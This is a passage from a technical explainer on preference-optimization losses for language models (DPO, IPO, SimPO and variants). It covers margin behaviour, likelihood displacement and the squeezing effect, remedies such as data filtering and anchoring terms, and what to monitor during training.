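Once the preferred response has gained on the rejected one, losses differ mainly in whether they keep pushing. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write many of them as a function of βΔ and identify them with standard losses for sorting items into two classes. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO the squared loss, and SLiC, an earlier method, the hinge loss. For one pair at β = 0.1:

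| Loss | Formula | Gap where the push ends | Effect beyond that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −log σ(βΔ) | none | keeps widening the gap, more and more weakly |
| Logistic with 10% label smoothing | −0.9 log σ(βΔ) − 0.1 log σ(−βΔ) | 22 nats | narrows the gap |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − βΔ) | 10 nats | none |
| Squared (IPO) | (Δ − 1/(2β))² | 5 nats | narrows the gap |

Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as (βΔ − 1)², which is lowest at Δ = 10 nats instead of 5. Copying β from one IPO implementation to another can therefore double the target margin. The hinge loss in the table is also their version. The original SLiC compares the two responses' log-probabilities without a reference model and adds a supervised term that raises the probability of the preferred response.

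Tang and colleagues expand the loss around Δ = 0 and show that all the smooth losses behave like a squared loss near that point. The first-order term rewards a larger gap, and the second-order term penalises its square. The ratio of the two derivatives sets the strength of that penalty, and it is half as large for the logistic loss as for their squared loss. DPO uses the logistic loss, so it needs a larger β to restrain the gap equally, even when the gap is too small for the difference in the losses' tails to matter.

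SimPO has a target margin but doesn't stop there. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and use each response's average log-probability per token:

L = −log σ(β × [average for y_w − average for y_l] − γ)

"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" recommends β between 2 and 2.5 and a target margin γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair reaches the target when the preferred response's average log-probability is 0.5 nats per token higher than the rejected response's. If both responses are 200 tokens long, their total log-probabilities then differ by 100 nats. At the target, the gradient weight is still 0.5, the same as for a pair at the start of DPO training. So γ shifts the logistic curve, and the gradient fades only at a larger margin.

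In SimPO's tests, increasing γ made the model rank more held-out pairs correctly. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers, rose and then fell. The average log-probability of preferred responses also fell, and the distribution of those log-probabilities flattened. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between fitting the rewards and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, but leave it for later work.

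### Softer labels, ties and margins for each pair

Soft labels with the ordinary cross-entropy loss also give a finite target. *C2-DPO* (2025), which treats DPO and IPO as two classification methods, observes that such labels keep the KL penalty from vanishing, as IPO does. In the simplest case, label smoothing, a developer treats each winner as if it had won with probability 1 − ε, and the best gap becomes log((1−ε)/ε) / β. This gap is finite but still very large when ε is small. At β = 0.1, smoothing of 1% gives 46 nats, 10% gives 22 and 20% gives 13.9. Matching IPO's 5 nats would require an ε of 38%.

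*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) compares label smoothing with robust DPO, which corrects for a known rate of flipped labels. The two methods have opposite effects on a pair with only one label. Smoothing adds ε times the loss for the reversed label, while robust DPO subtracts it and rescales the result. With enough labels, robust DPO removes the bias that flips introduce. On a pair with only one label, it strengthens the push towards a larger margin, and that push no longer fades to zero as the margin grows.

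Tied pairs also restrain margin growth, but developers usually discard them. Chen, Yang and colleagues cite the makers of Llama 3, who discard pairs of similar quality before DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best margin for a true tie is zero, so such pairs would hold the language model near its reference log-ratio. To test this, Chen, Yang and colleagues generated 32 translations of each Chinese sentence. They used the best-scoring and worst-scoring translations as a clear pair, and the two closest in score as a tied pair.

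A DPO model trained only on the clear pairs was nearly certain about most new tied pairs, in one direction or the other. At β = 0.1 its margins on them averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, reduced the KL divergence but hurt translation quality. The researchers then replaced Bradley–Terry with an older model that allows ties:

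P(y_w wins) = σ(βΔ − α), with the remaining probability going to a tie or a loss

With α set to log 3, about 1.1, two equally good responses tie half the time. Clear pairs still push the margin up, but tied pairs now pull it towards zero. The spread of margins on new tied pairs fell to 1.3, and translation quality stayed close to that of DPO on clear pairs, with a smaller KL divergence. For clear pairs alone, this loss still has no finite minimum, so the benefit depends on having enough ties.

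Developers can also vary the margin according to how much better the preferred response is. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, note that some preferred responses are only slightly better, while others avoid something harmful. They subtract an offset from βΔ inside the logistic function, with a larger offset for stronger preferences. *Dynamic Target Margins* replaces a fixed margin with one based on each pair's rewards. The logistic tail remains, so these offsets change which pairs get the strongest push but don't cap βΔ for any pair.

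Limiting each pair's margin separately requires a loss that is lowest at an estimated reward difference for that pair. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* uses such a loss to train the language model to match the reward differences given by a separate reward model. This restores the finite rewards that Azar and colleagues credited to RLHF, but developers again need a reliable reward model, which they must train on noisy labels. The paper's more cautious version maximises the worst-case improvement across a set of plausible reward models.

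For any logistic loss, the gap eventually reaches roughly the sum of the labels' log-odds and any offset, divided by β, unless training stops first. A smaller β or a larger offset therefore widens the gap, and extra epochs give it more time to grow. Near-certain labels also widen it by raising the log-odds, and they are common when a developer pairs a strong model's response with a weak one's. Without a reference model, the loss no longer measures the gap relative to where the model started, so a pair that the original model ranked wrongly requires a larger change.

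### Do the differences matter in practice?

Experiments on summarisation support the theory about runaway gaps. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, trained a model with 770 million parameters on human comparisons of summaries. Another model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, judged its summaries against those it wrote before preference training. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss it rose about as quickly and stayed up. By the end, the average gap was about 73 nats for DPO at β = 0.1 and 4.7 for the squared loss at β = 0.5. (The latter is above the nominal target of 2 nats but far from a runaway.)

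Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature, which is how sharply a loss bends around its minimum. DPO's loss at β = 0.1 is about 0.0007 when the gap is 73 nats and 0.00005 when it is 100, so two models can have almost the same loss and very different probabilities. The paper bounds the distance between the trained model and the best one the loss could produce. The bound worsens as curvature falls, and also when the dataset contains few of the responses that this best model would write.

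Tang and colleagues found smaller differences on the same kind of data. They trained summarisation models with several losses and many values of β, and used a larger model trained on human preferences to judge the results. For every loss, quality first rose with the KL divergence from the starting model and then fell. The losses reached similar peak quality at similar divergences. The squared loss did best with β at about 1, and most of the others with β at about 10. In a second test, with PaLM 2 as the judge, all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

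The two papers' results are compatible if the main advantage of the squared loss is that it reduces the harm from long training. Tang and colleagues compared the best checkpoints, while Agarwal and colleagues followed their runs well past the peak. A developer who tunes β and stops training in time may gain little from IPO.

Benchmarks of chat quality even favour DPO. In the comparisons by Meng and colleagues, with tuned settings for each method, IPO trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups after a correction for length:

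| Starting model | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 11.8% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8% | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 14.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3% | 35.6% | 44.7% |

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, IPO beat DPO in one of the four setups. SimPO did better still on both benchmarks, despite having no reference term and no ceiling on its margin. Its divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small in practice, which Meng and colleagues attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models. They warn that without explicit regularisation a model could, in principle, reach a low loss and yet degenerate. These win rates don't measure calibration or variety, so a method can rank first in this table and still damage both.

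### What a bounded ratio leaves open

IPO restrains the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that this is not the same as keeping the model close to the reference model. Like the DPO loss, the IPO loss doesn't change if both responses become less likely by the same factor.

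In an appendix, Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution when the sampled responses include everything the reference model can write, and give a counterexample for when they don't. It has three responses, each with a reference probability of one third, and the data never include the last one. With an 80–20 preference between the first two and β = 0.1, IPO fixes the ratio of their probabilities at about 20 to 1. Probabilities of 63.5%, 3.2% and 33.3% satisfy this, but so do 0.95%, 0.05% and 99%. The KL-penalised objective would distinguish between these solutions because it averages over everything the model writes, but the pairwise loss can't.

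This exception is the normal case for a language model, because a prompt has vastly more possible responses than any dataset contains. The probabilities of responses outside the data depend on the starting point, the optimiser and the parameters they share with responses in the data. If each response had its own adjustable score, the third response above would end at 17.5%, about half its original share, because the first gained more than the second lost. With shared parameters, that result is not guaranteed, and even the preferred response can lose probability, an effect known as likelihood displacement. Jiang and colleagues propose adding a supervised term on the data that trained the reference model, so that the pairs are not the only constraint on the probabilities.

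*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that DPO's minimum gives a response in the data a positive probability whenever the reference model does. But the proof assumes that every response has some chance of winning any comparison and that the training loss reflects those chances. The training data don't meet this condition for a response labelled only once, as the loser.

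Tang and colleagues measured how closely the restraint from a pairwise loss matches that from a KL penalty. Near the starting point, the pairwise loss penalises the average squared gap on the dataset's responses, while the gradient of the KL penalty corresponds to the same quantity on the model's own responses. In their summarisation runs, the squared gap and the KL divergence moved together while the model was close to the reference. The link weakened when β was small and the gaps grew rapidly, so the pairwise loss controls divergence least well in these runs, where control matters most.

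### How the choice of sampled responses shapes the solution

IPO's optimum depends on which responses raters compare most often, because IPO rewards win rates and a response's win rate depends on its opponents. DPO's optimum does not, provided that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and every pair has plenty of labels. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, with any fixed way of sampling, a response that beats every other can still fail to rank first under IPO. Suppose A beats both B and C 60–40, while B beats C 95–5. If raters see all three equally often, A's win rate is 57% and B's is 62%, so B ranks first because it beats C so often. If C makes up only a tenth of the samples and A and B share the rest equally, A leads by 55.5% to 50%.

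Sampling better responses reduces variety. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, and both almost always beat a poor response C. Comparisons with C hardly separate A from B. If all three are sampled equally, IPO at β = 0.1 puts a gap of about 1.6 nats between A and B, or odds of 5 to 1 if they were equally likely before training. Without C, the gap is 2.3 nats and the odds are 10 to 1. Chen, He and colleagues prove that this sharpening occurs for a broad class of consistent rankings, and find that DPO depends on the sampled responses in a similar way when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

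The effect can accumulate when a developer trains in rounds, because each new model supplies responses for the next round and the reference model often changes too. In the 80–20 example, IPO at β = 0.1 adds 3 nats to the gap each round if the latest model becomes the reference. After five rounds the gap is 15 nats, more than DPO's single-round target of 13.9. With a fixed reference, it would stay at 3. If each round's reference lies halfway (in log-probability) between the latest model and the original, the gap levels off at 6.

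Chen, He and colleagues show that, under such rankings, fully replacing the reference eventually leaves a single response. Partial replacement prevents complete collapse, but the model can still come arbitrarily close to it as β falls, as the reference follows the latest model more closely, or as more samples come from that model. Starting from a more varied reference doesn't prevent this in the long run. If preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the same settings can make the model's most likely response rotate indefinitely.

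They checked these predictions on preference tables built from human ratings of four responses to each prompt. 4,924 tables had a consistent ranking and 118 contained circular preferences. Weaker penalties and faster-moving references produced more concentration in the consistent tables and more oscillation in the circular ones. These tests simulated the update formula without training a language model, so they leave out the shared parameters and finite training that affect a real run. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* accounts for finite training by analysing DPO, IPO and SLiC after a limited number of steps instead of at convergence. It describes how performance on new pairs declines as label noise rises.

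## Why the preferred response can lose probability, and how to prevent it

During DPO training, the preferred response often becomes less likely than it was at the start, even as the loss keeps falling. This can happen because the loss depends only on the log-ratio gap Δ, which is why the earlier example pair had the same loss at log-probabilities of −37 and −41 as at −45 and −49. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this drop in the average log-probability of preferred responses likelihood displacement. The drop may come late, as in a run plotted in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), where the preferred response's probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected one's falls throughout.

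The two responses themselves have negligible probability to lose. The rejected response in the example started at a log-probability of −38, or a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so no user would notice if that exact response disappeared. The change matters because the probabilities of similar responses move together. In a one-step test, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* found that raising the probability of a preferred response also raised that of close paraphrases and hardly affected unrelated responses. When a preferred response becomes less likely, similar responses can too, and their combined probability may be large. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

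### The squeezing effect

One of the two terms in the DPO gradient lowers the probability of the rejected response. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed the effect of this term by itself and found that most of the probability it removes goes to whichever output was already the most likely. They named this the squeezing effect.

A language model first computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

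p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

A gradient step of size η against output k lowers k's logit by η(1 − p_k) and raises the logit of every other output i by ηp_i, where p_i is the probability of output i. The logit of the most likely of the other outputs therefore rises the most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) explains the intuition that a model can make an output less likely by lowering its logit or by increasing the softmax denominator, and that raising the logit of the most likely other output increases the denominator fastest.

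Suppose a model gives four outputs probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and one gradient step of size 1 lowers the log-probability of the last. The logits change by +0.60, +0.30, +0.09 and −0.99. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 1.093, 0.405, 0.098 and 0.004. Dividing these by their sum, 1.600, gives new probabilities of 0.683, 0.253, 0.062 and 0.002. Only the most likely output gains probability. Less than 0.008 of its 0.083 gain comes from the penalised output, and the rest comes from the two middle outputs, which the step did not directly target.

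The result depends heavily on which output the step pushes down:

| Output pushed down | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (start) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.93 |
| first | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 | 1.01 |
| second | 0.809 | 0.110 | 0.073 | 0.007 | 0.64 |
| fourth | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 | 0.79 |

Pushing down the second output raises the leader's probability even more, but about nine tenths of that gain comes from the second output itself, which the step was meant to suppress. When the step pushes down the fourth output instead, only about one tenth of the leader's gain comes from the fourth. An unlikely rejected output has almost no probability to lose, so most of the gain comes from other outputs. Ren and Sutherland also list a general trend that the leader gains more when the penalised output is less likely. In this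 example the leader gains less, and the harm is that the second and third outputs lose probability.

For a very small step, an output other than the penalised output k gains probability only if its current probability exceeds Σp_j² − p_k. Fewer outputs therefore tend to gain when the distribution is peaked than when it is flat. With the starting probabilities above and the fourth output penalised, the threshold is 0.448, and only the most likely output exceeds it. If the first three outputs had probability 0.33 each, the threshold would be 0.317 and all three would gain.

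DPO also pushes the preferred response up, which can cancel the squeeze. If both responses were single tokens after the same prompt, and each token had its own free logit, the terms in p_i would cancel. The preferred token's logit would rise, the rejected token's would fall by the same amount and the others would not change, so the preferred token would always gain probability. In longer responses, this cancellation stops after the first token where they differ, because the model then predicts each response from different preceding text, and only the downward push acts directly along the rejected one. The same weights compute all these predictions, so a squeeze in one spreads to others. According to Ren, it spreads further when the squeeze is severe and when the texts are similar in the model's internal representation.

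### Where the probability went in trained models

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of many kinds of response, including the preferred and rejected responses and paraphrases of each. During SFT, the log-probability of the preferred response rose steadily. During DPO, the log-probability of every kind of response they tracked eventually fell. The preferred response fell more slowly than its paraphrases, because DPO directly pushes up only the preferred response, and the rejected response fell faster than its paraphrases.

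To find where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred responses. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, a larger increase than the preferred response's own rise during SFT, from −130 to −90. DPO had therefore made the model put much more probability on its most likely next token, whether or not that token belonged in a good answer. They suggest that this could explain why some preference-trained models repeat phrases. Eight epochs is a lot of training on the same pairs, however, and a single epoch would presumably show a smaller effect.

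They also confirmed that the decline is worse after longer SFT before DPO. This fits the arithmetic, since longer SFT tends to make the distribution more peaked.

Rejected responses do the most harm when the model was unlikely to write them, and such responses are common in ready-made datasets, where people or other models wrote both texts. The DPO weight on a pair shrinks only slowly as the gap grows. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai et al., 2025) describes a vulnerable region where the modelled preference σ(βΔ) is roughly between 0.8 and 0.99, which at β = 0.1 means gaps of 13.9 to 46 nats. The model already separates these pairs well, but training on them keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response that was already improbable.

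### Similar pairs

Razin and colleagues produced displacement with one prompt and one-token responses, a setting so simple that the cancellation above should have prevented it. Displacement still occurred because logits can't change independently. A model computes each logit as the inner product of a hidden embedding vector, which represents the text so far, and the token's unembedding vector. Training on a pair shifts the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which moves the logits of all tokens at once.

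In a made-up one-dimensional example, the tokens Yes, No and Never have unembeddings of +1, −1 and −2. Training the model to prefer No to Never shifts the hidden embedding by a multiple of (−1) − (−2) = +1, towards Yes. If the model starts with 80% on No and 10% on each of the others, a shift of 1 lowers No to 51% and Never to 2%, and raises Yes to 47%. The log-ratio of No to Never rises by 1 nat, so the loss falls even though No has become less likely. In a real model, training also changes the unembeddings, which favours the preferred token, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

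Razin and colleagues used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model whether it agrees. They first fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and averaged the largest drop during training over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | mainly Yes |
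| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, but also no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, but also sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |

The last row shows the largest drop, but its displacement is benign. In the other rows, the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, and some of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. IPO gave similar results, so a finite target for the gap does not prevent this here. Results were also similar for models that had not gone through SFT first.

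For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let S_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response, and S_l the same for the rejected one. Then

CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

If S_w is (3, 1) and S_l is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If S_l is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4, and the preferred response is less likely to lose probability. Roughly, the first term reflects how much training against the rejected response lowers the preferred response's probability, and the second reflects how much training towards the preferred response raises it. In the full theory, each product of two embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2. Most of these coefficients were positive in practice, so the score sets them all to 1.

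They tested the score on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with rated responses, by training separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a measure proposed in earlier work, did not predict displacement, and neither did comparing only the final hidden embeddings. Two responses can therefore be worded quite differently and still have internal representations similar enough to cause displacement.

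### When training on refusals produced fewer refusals

In one experiment, *Unintentional Unalignment* tried to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over other responses. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. Because the models already refused often, more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals.

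DPO then reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Lowering the probability of one refusal had made refusals in general less likely, much as lowering the probability of "Never" also lowered that of "No". Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so this wasn't a trade of safety for usefulness.

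Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores. They used a version of the score that averages over positions instead of summing, because the summed score tends to be higher when the rejected response is the longer one. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rate fell again when they kept more. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals mostly had high scores, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. Computing the scores takes only one pass of the model over the dataset, but filtering discards at least 85% of the comparisons. The paper also leaves open whether filtering helps with ordinary instruction-following, where displacement may often be benign.

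A later test suggests that the damage depends a good deal on the training settings. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, repeated the Gemma experiment with one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Plain DPO lowered the refusal rate on training prompts only from 80.5% to 77.0%, and dropping half of the pairs by CHES score raised it to 84.6%.

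Discarding similar pairs may also waste information. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that such a pair can still be useful locally even if it doesn't suit a margin-based loss. Its method searches for small perturbations that raise the probability of the preferred response while lowering that of the rejected one.

### Anchoring the preferred response

Instead of removing pairs, a developer can add a term that rewards the preferred response's own probability:

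L = −log σ(βΔ) − λ log π(y_w | x)

With λ = 0.05, the outcome at −37 and −41 now has a loss of 0.44 + 1.85 = 2.29, and the one at −45 and −49 has a loss of 0.44 + 2.25 = 2.69. The added term pulls the preferred response's log-probability up with constant strength λ. DPO's own pull starts at β/2, which is also 0.05 when β = 0.1, and weakens as the gap between the two responses widens. The added term therefore dominates late in a run, and training increasingly resembles SFT on the preferred responses, which is a reason to check their quality before choosing a large λ.

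In the refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but filtering the data raised it more. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which likelihood terms prevented collapse on mathematical data but did poorly on several popular chat benchmarks. Likelihood terms also add a setting to tune.

Mathematical data need an anchor more than most because a right and a wrong solution may differ in a single token. In an example from Mao and colleagues, the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05, a difference of only 2.8 nats. If the reference model found the two equally likely and β is 0.1, the DPO weight has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.43, so training still pushes the two responses apart almost as hard as at the start. Raising β would make the weight on such pairs fall faster but would underfit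 pairs whose responses overlap less.

Mao and colleagues trace the trouble to the logarithm. When training raises a token's probability, the gradient on its logit, 1 − p, shrinks as it succeeds. When training lowers the probability, the same gradient grows. Their bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss makes the gradient shrink in both directions away from the reference model. For a rejected token that starts at 0.2:

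| Current probability | Ordinary downward gradient | BNF gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

Both columns leave out the division by response length. The BNF loss needs neither pairs nor β. On models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it roughly matched DPO and SimPO on two question-answering benchmarks and lost less ability on four reasoning benchmarks. BNF is better suited to preventing a runaway fall in probability than to reversing one, because it also weakens the upward pull on a preferred token that has dropped below its reference probability. A preferred token that has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02 gets a pull of 0.08, where SFT would give 0.98.

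Other proposals change the divergence used in DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) starts from the observation that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses towards zero, and examines which divergences avoid this while keeping the loss computable.

### Making rejected responses less unlikely

The squeezing arithmetic suggests a counterintuitive remedy: training on the rejected responses first. Ren and Sutherland included both responses of every pair in the SFT stage and then ran DPO as usual. This made the rejected responses fairly likely before DPO began to push them down, so there was more probability to take from them. Other responses declined more slowly than in the ordinary pipeline, and the model's most likely tokens gained less.

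Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons with either ChatGPT or Claude as the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude, and after six epochs, 67% and 54%. However, the method requires teaching a model to write answers that someone rejected. This does little harm if both answers are decent, but if the rejected answers are dangerous instructions, a developer would have to rely on DPO to undo that training completely.

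Sampling pairs from the current model avoids that problem, because a response the model has just written is usually not improbable. Ren and Sutherland offer this as an explanation for why DPO on such on-policy pairs often beats DPO on a fixed dataset. This requires generating new responses and getting them judged, and repeating both steps as the model changes if the pairs are to stay on-policy.

On-policy sampling doesn't solve the similarity problem, however, and can make it worse. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled each pair from the model before training it, and two samples from a cautious model are likely to be two refusals. They saw no displacement when they used human-labelled responses from a diverse set of models. Ideally a pair would contain two clearly different responses that the model might plausibly have written, but a developer may have to sample many responses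 to find such a pair.

Zhang and colleagues keep improbable rejected responses in the data but reduce their influence. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a weight

w = σ((average log-probability per token − floor) / τ)

where the floor marks the level at which a response counts as already unlikely, and τ controls how gradual the change is. With a floor of −3 and τ = 0.5, a response averaging −2 nats per token keeps 88% of its weight, and one averaging −5 keeps 2%. They tried this on a model with 72 billion parameters that handles images and text, taking most of the rejected responses from the model itself. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of questions involving images, was 74.6%, against 71.1% with DPO and 70.2% before training. The full method also changed the SFT stage, though the paper's ablations credit the weight with most of the gain.

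### Flatter minima in logit space

Luo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) change the optimiser, using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), and keep the pairs and the loss the same. SAM moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss is flat.

Their analysis tracks the differences between the model's probabilities and the label it is training on. In a simplified model with fixed hidden embeddings, an ordinary step multiplies each component of these differences by about 1 − ημλ, where λ is now the curvature of the loss in that direction and μ is the squared length of the embedding. For a rejected response, η is in effect negative, so the factor is above 1 and the components grow, fastest where curvature is highest. This produces the squeeze. SAM adds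 a term in λ² that counteracts this growth, provided ρ has the right sign. With ημ = −0.1 and λ = 0.5, a component grows by 5% per step, and a SAM correction of strength 0.5 reduces that to 3.75%.

Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the computation, so Luo and colleagues perturb only the output layer, which adds 2–3% to the training time. In their runs, the preferred responses gained probability and the most likely response stopped gaining it. A Pythia model's win rate over its SFT version rose from 70.5% to 72.3% on HH-RLHF and from 84.2% to 89.6% on summaries of Reddit posts. In the refusal test, the refusal rate on training prompts rose to 81.4% with the method alone and to 93.2% when it was combined with CHES filtering. The gains depend on the perturbation size, ρ. The method helped on both datasets at 10⁻⁴, but at 10⁻² the win rate on HH-RLHF fell to 65.5%, lower than without the method.

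### When pushing responses down helps

Two papers suggest that the push against rejected responses is not the only cause of these problems, and that developers should not weaken it as far as possible.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models on problems with checkable answers and penalised wrong answers without rewarding right ones. Reasoning improved, both for single attempts and for many attempts per problem, and the outputs stayed diverse. In many cases it equalled or beat standard reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to the same redistribution that causes squeezing, since the probability moves to alternatives that were already plausible under the model. The effect on diversity depends on which output is penalised, and a model trained on its own samples is penalised most often for its most likely mistakes. In the four-output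 table, if the 0.60 output is wrong and training pushes it down, every alternative gains probability and entropy rises from 0.93 to 1.01, whereas pushing down the 0.01 output lowers entropy to 0.79.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, object to explaining whole DPO runs by the effect of a single downward step. They split the DPO gradient into its upward and downward parts and measured, at each stage of training, whether each part moved the model towards the responses it would eventually write. On prompts like those in the training data, the upward part accounted for most of the movement towards those responses. On prompts from a different dataset, the upward part at first moved the model towards them while the downward part moved it away, and later in training this reversed.

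The downward push pulled the other way, but removing it early in training lowered win rates, which suggests that it had been acting as a regulariser. Removing the upward push later in training also lowered win rates. A schedule that shifted the emphasis from upward to downward pushes during training gave higher win rates than standard DPO. The study didn't test calibration, and moving towards the final responses doesn't show that those responses are good. Still, the results are evidence against simply deleting the downward push, particularly at the start.

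### Displacement is not mode collapse

Displacement is a fall in the probability of the preferred response, while mode collapse is the concentration of probability on a few responses. Either can happen without the other. If a preferred answer falls from 60% to 20% and four other answers share the lost probability, displacement has occurred but the output has become more varied. The same is true when a model that used to refuse a request in nearly the same words every time starts complying in a dozen different ways. Conversely, training towards the target distribution at a small β can move nearly all the probability onto the preferred response, causing mode collapse without displacement.

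Displacement turns into collapse when the same output keeps receiving the freed probability. In the four-output example, five steps of size 1 against the last output raise the most likely output from 60% to 97%, even though the penalised output started at only 1%. With DPO, the weight on the pair would shrink during training and slow this down. Collapse is most likely when the distribution is already peaked, the model was already unlikely to write the rejected responses, and training passes over the same pairs many times. The output that gains may not be the preferred response, or even a good one, so a model can end up repeating an answer that no rater chose.

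## What to record during training and when to stop

The DPO loss can keep falling while the model gets worse, so developers need to track other measurements during training. Some only require computing the model's probabilities on held-out preference pairs. Others require sampling several answers to each prompt in a fixed set at every checkpoint.

| Quantity | Source | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
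| Log-probability of preferred responses | held-out pairs | a small fall is common, a large one means displacement |
| Log-probability of rejected responses | held-out pairs | shows how much of the margin comes from pushing these down |
| Margin βΔ | held-out pairs | shows whether training separates the pairs |
| Token entropy | fresh samples | a fall means the model is concentrating on fewer continuations |
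| KL from the reference model | fresh samples | shows how far the model has moved, but not whether the move was good |
| Quality and variety | fresh samples | the closest measure of what users will get |

The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses need separate curves because the margin combines them. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which studies DPO with an added supervised term, at least 96% of the growth in the margin came from rejected responses becoming less likely. The margin was about 7 with the 4-bit weights used in training but about 3 with 16-bit weights, so margins are only comparable at the same precision.

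A fall in the preferred responses' log-probability is not always a bad sign. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that the reference model has often had supervised training on those same responses. The responses' average log-ratio then approximates −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which starts at zero and cannot rise above it. In their runs, quality first rose and then declined as this value fell.

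*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) supports a stricter reading. Across 16 DPO configurations for customer-service agents, an increase in the likelihood of preferred responses over the reference model was a better guide to choosing a checkpoint than margin or accuracy. The task may explain the difference, since a tool call, unlike a summary, often has only one correct form.

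### Why loss and preference accuracy can hide a collapse

Preference accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive log-ratio gap Δ. Like the loss, it covers only the responses in the pairs, but a collapsed model may have put most of its probability on other responses.

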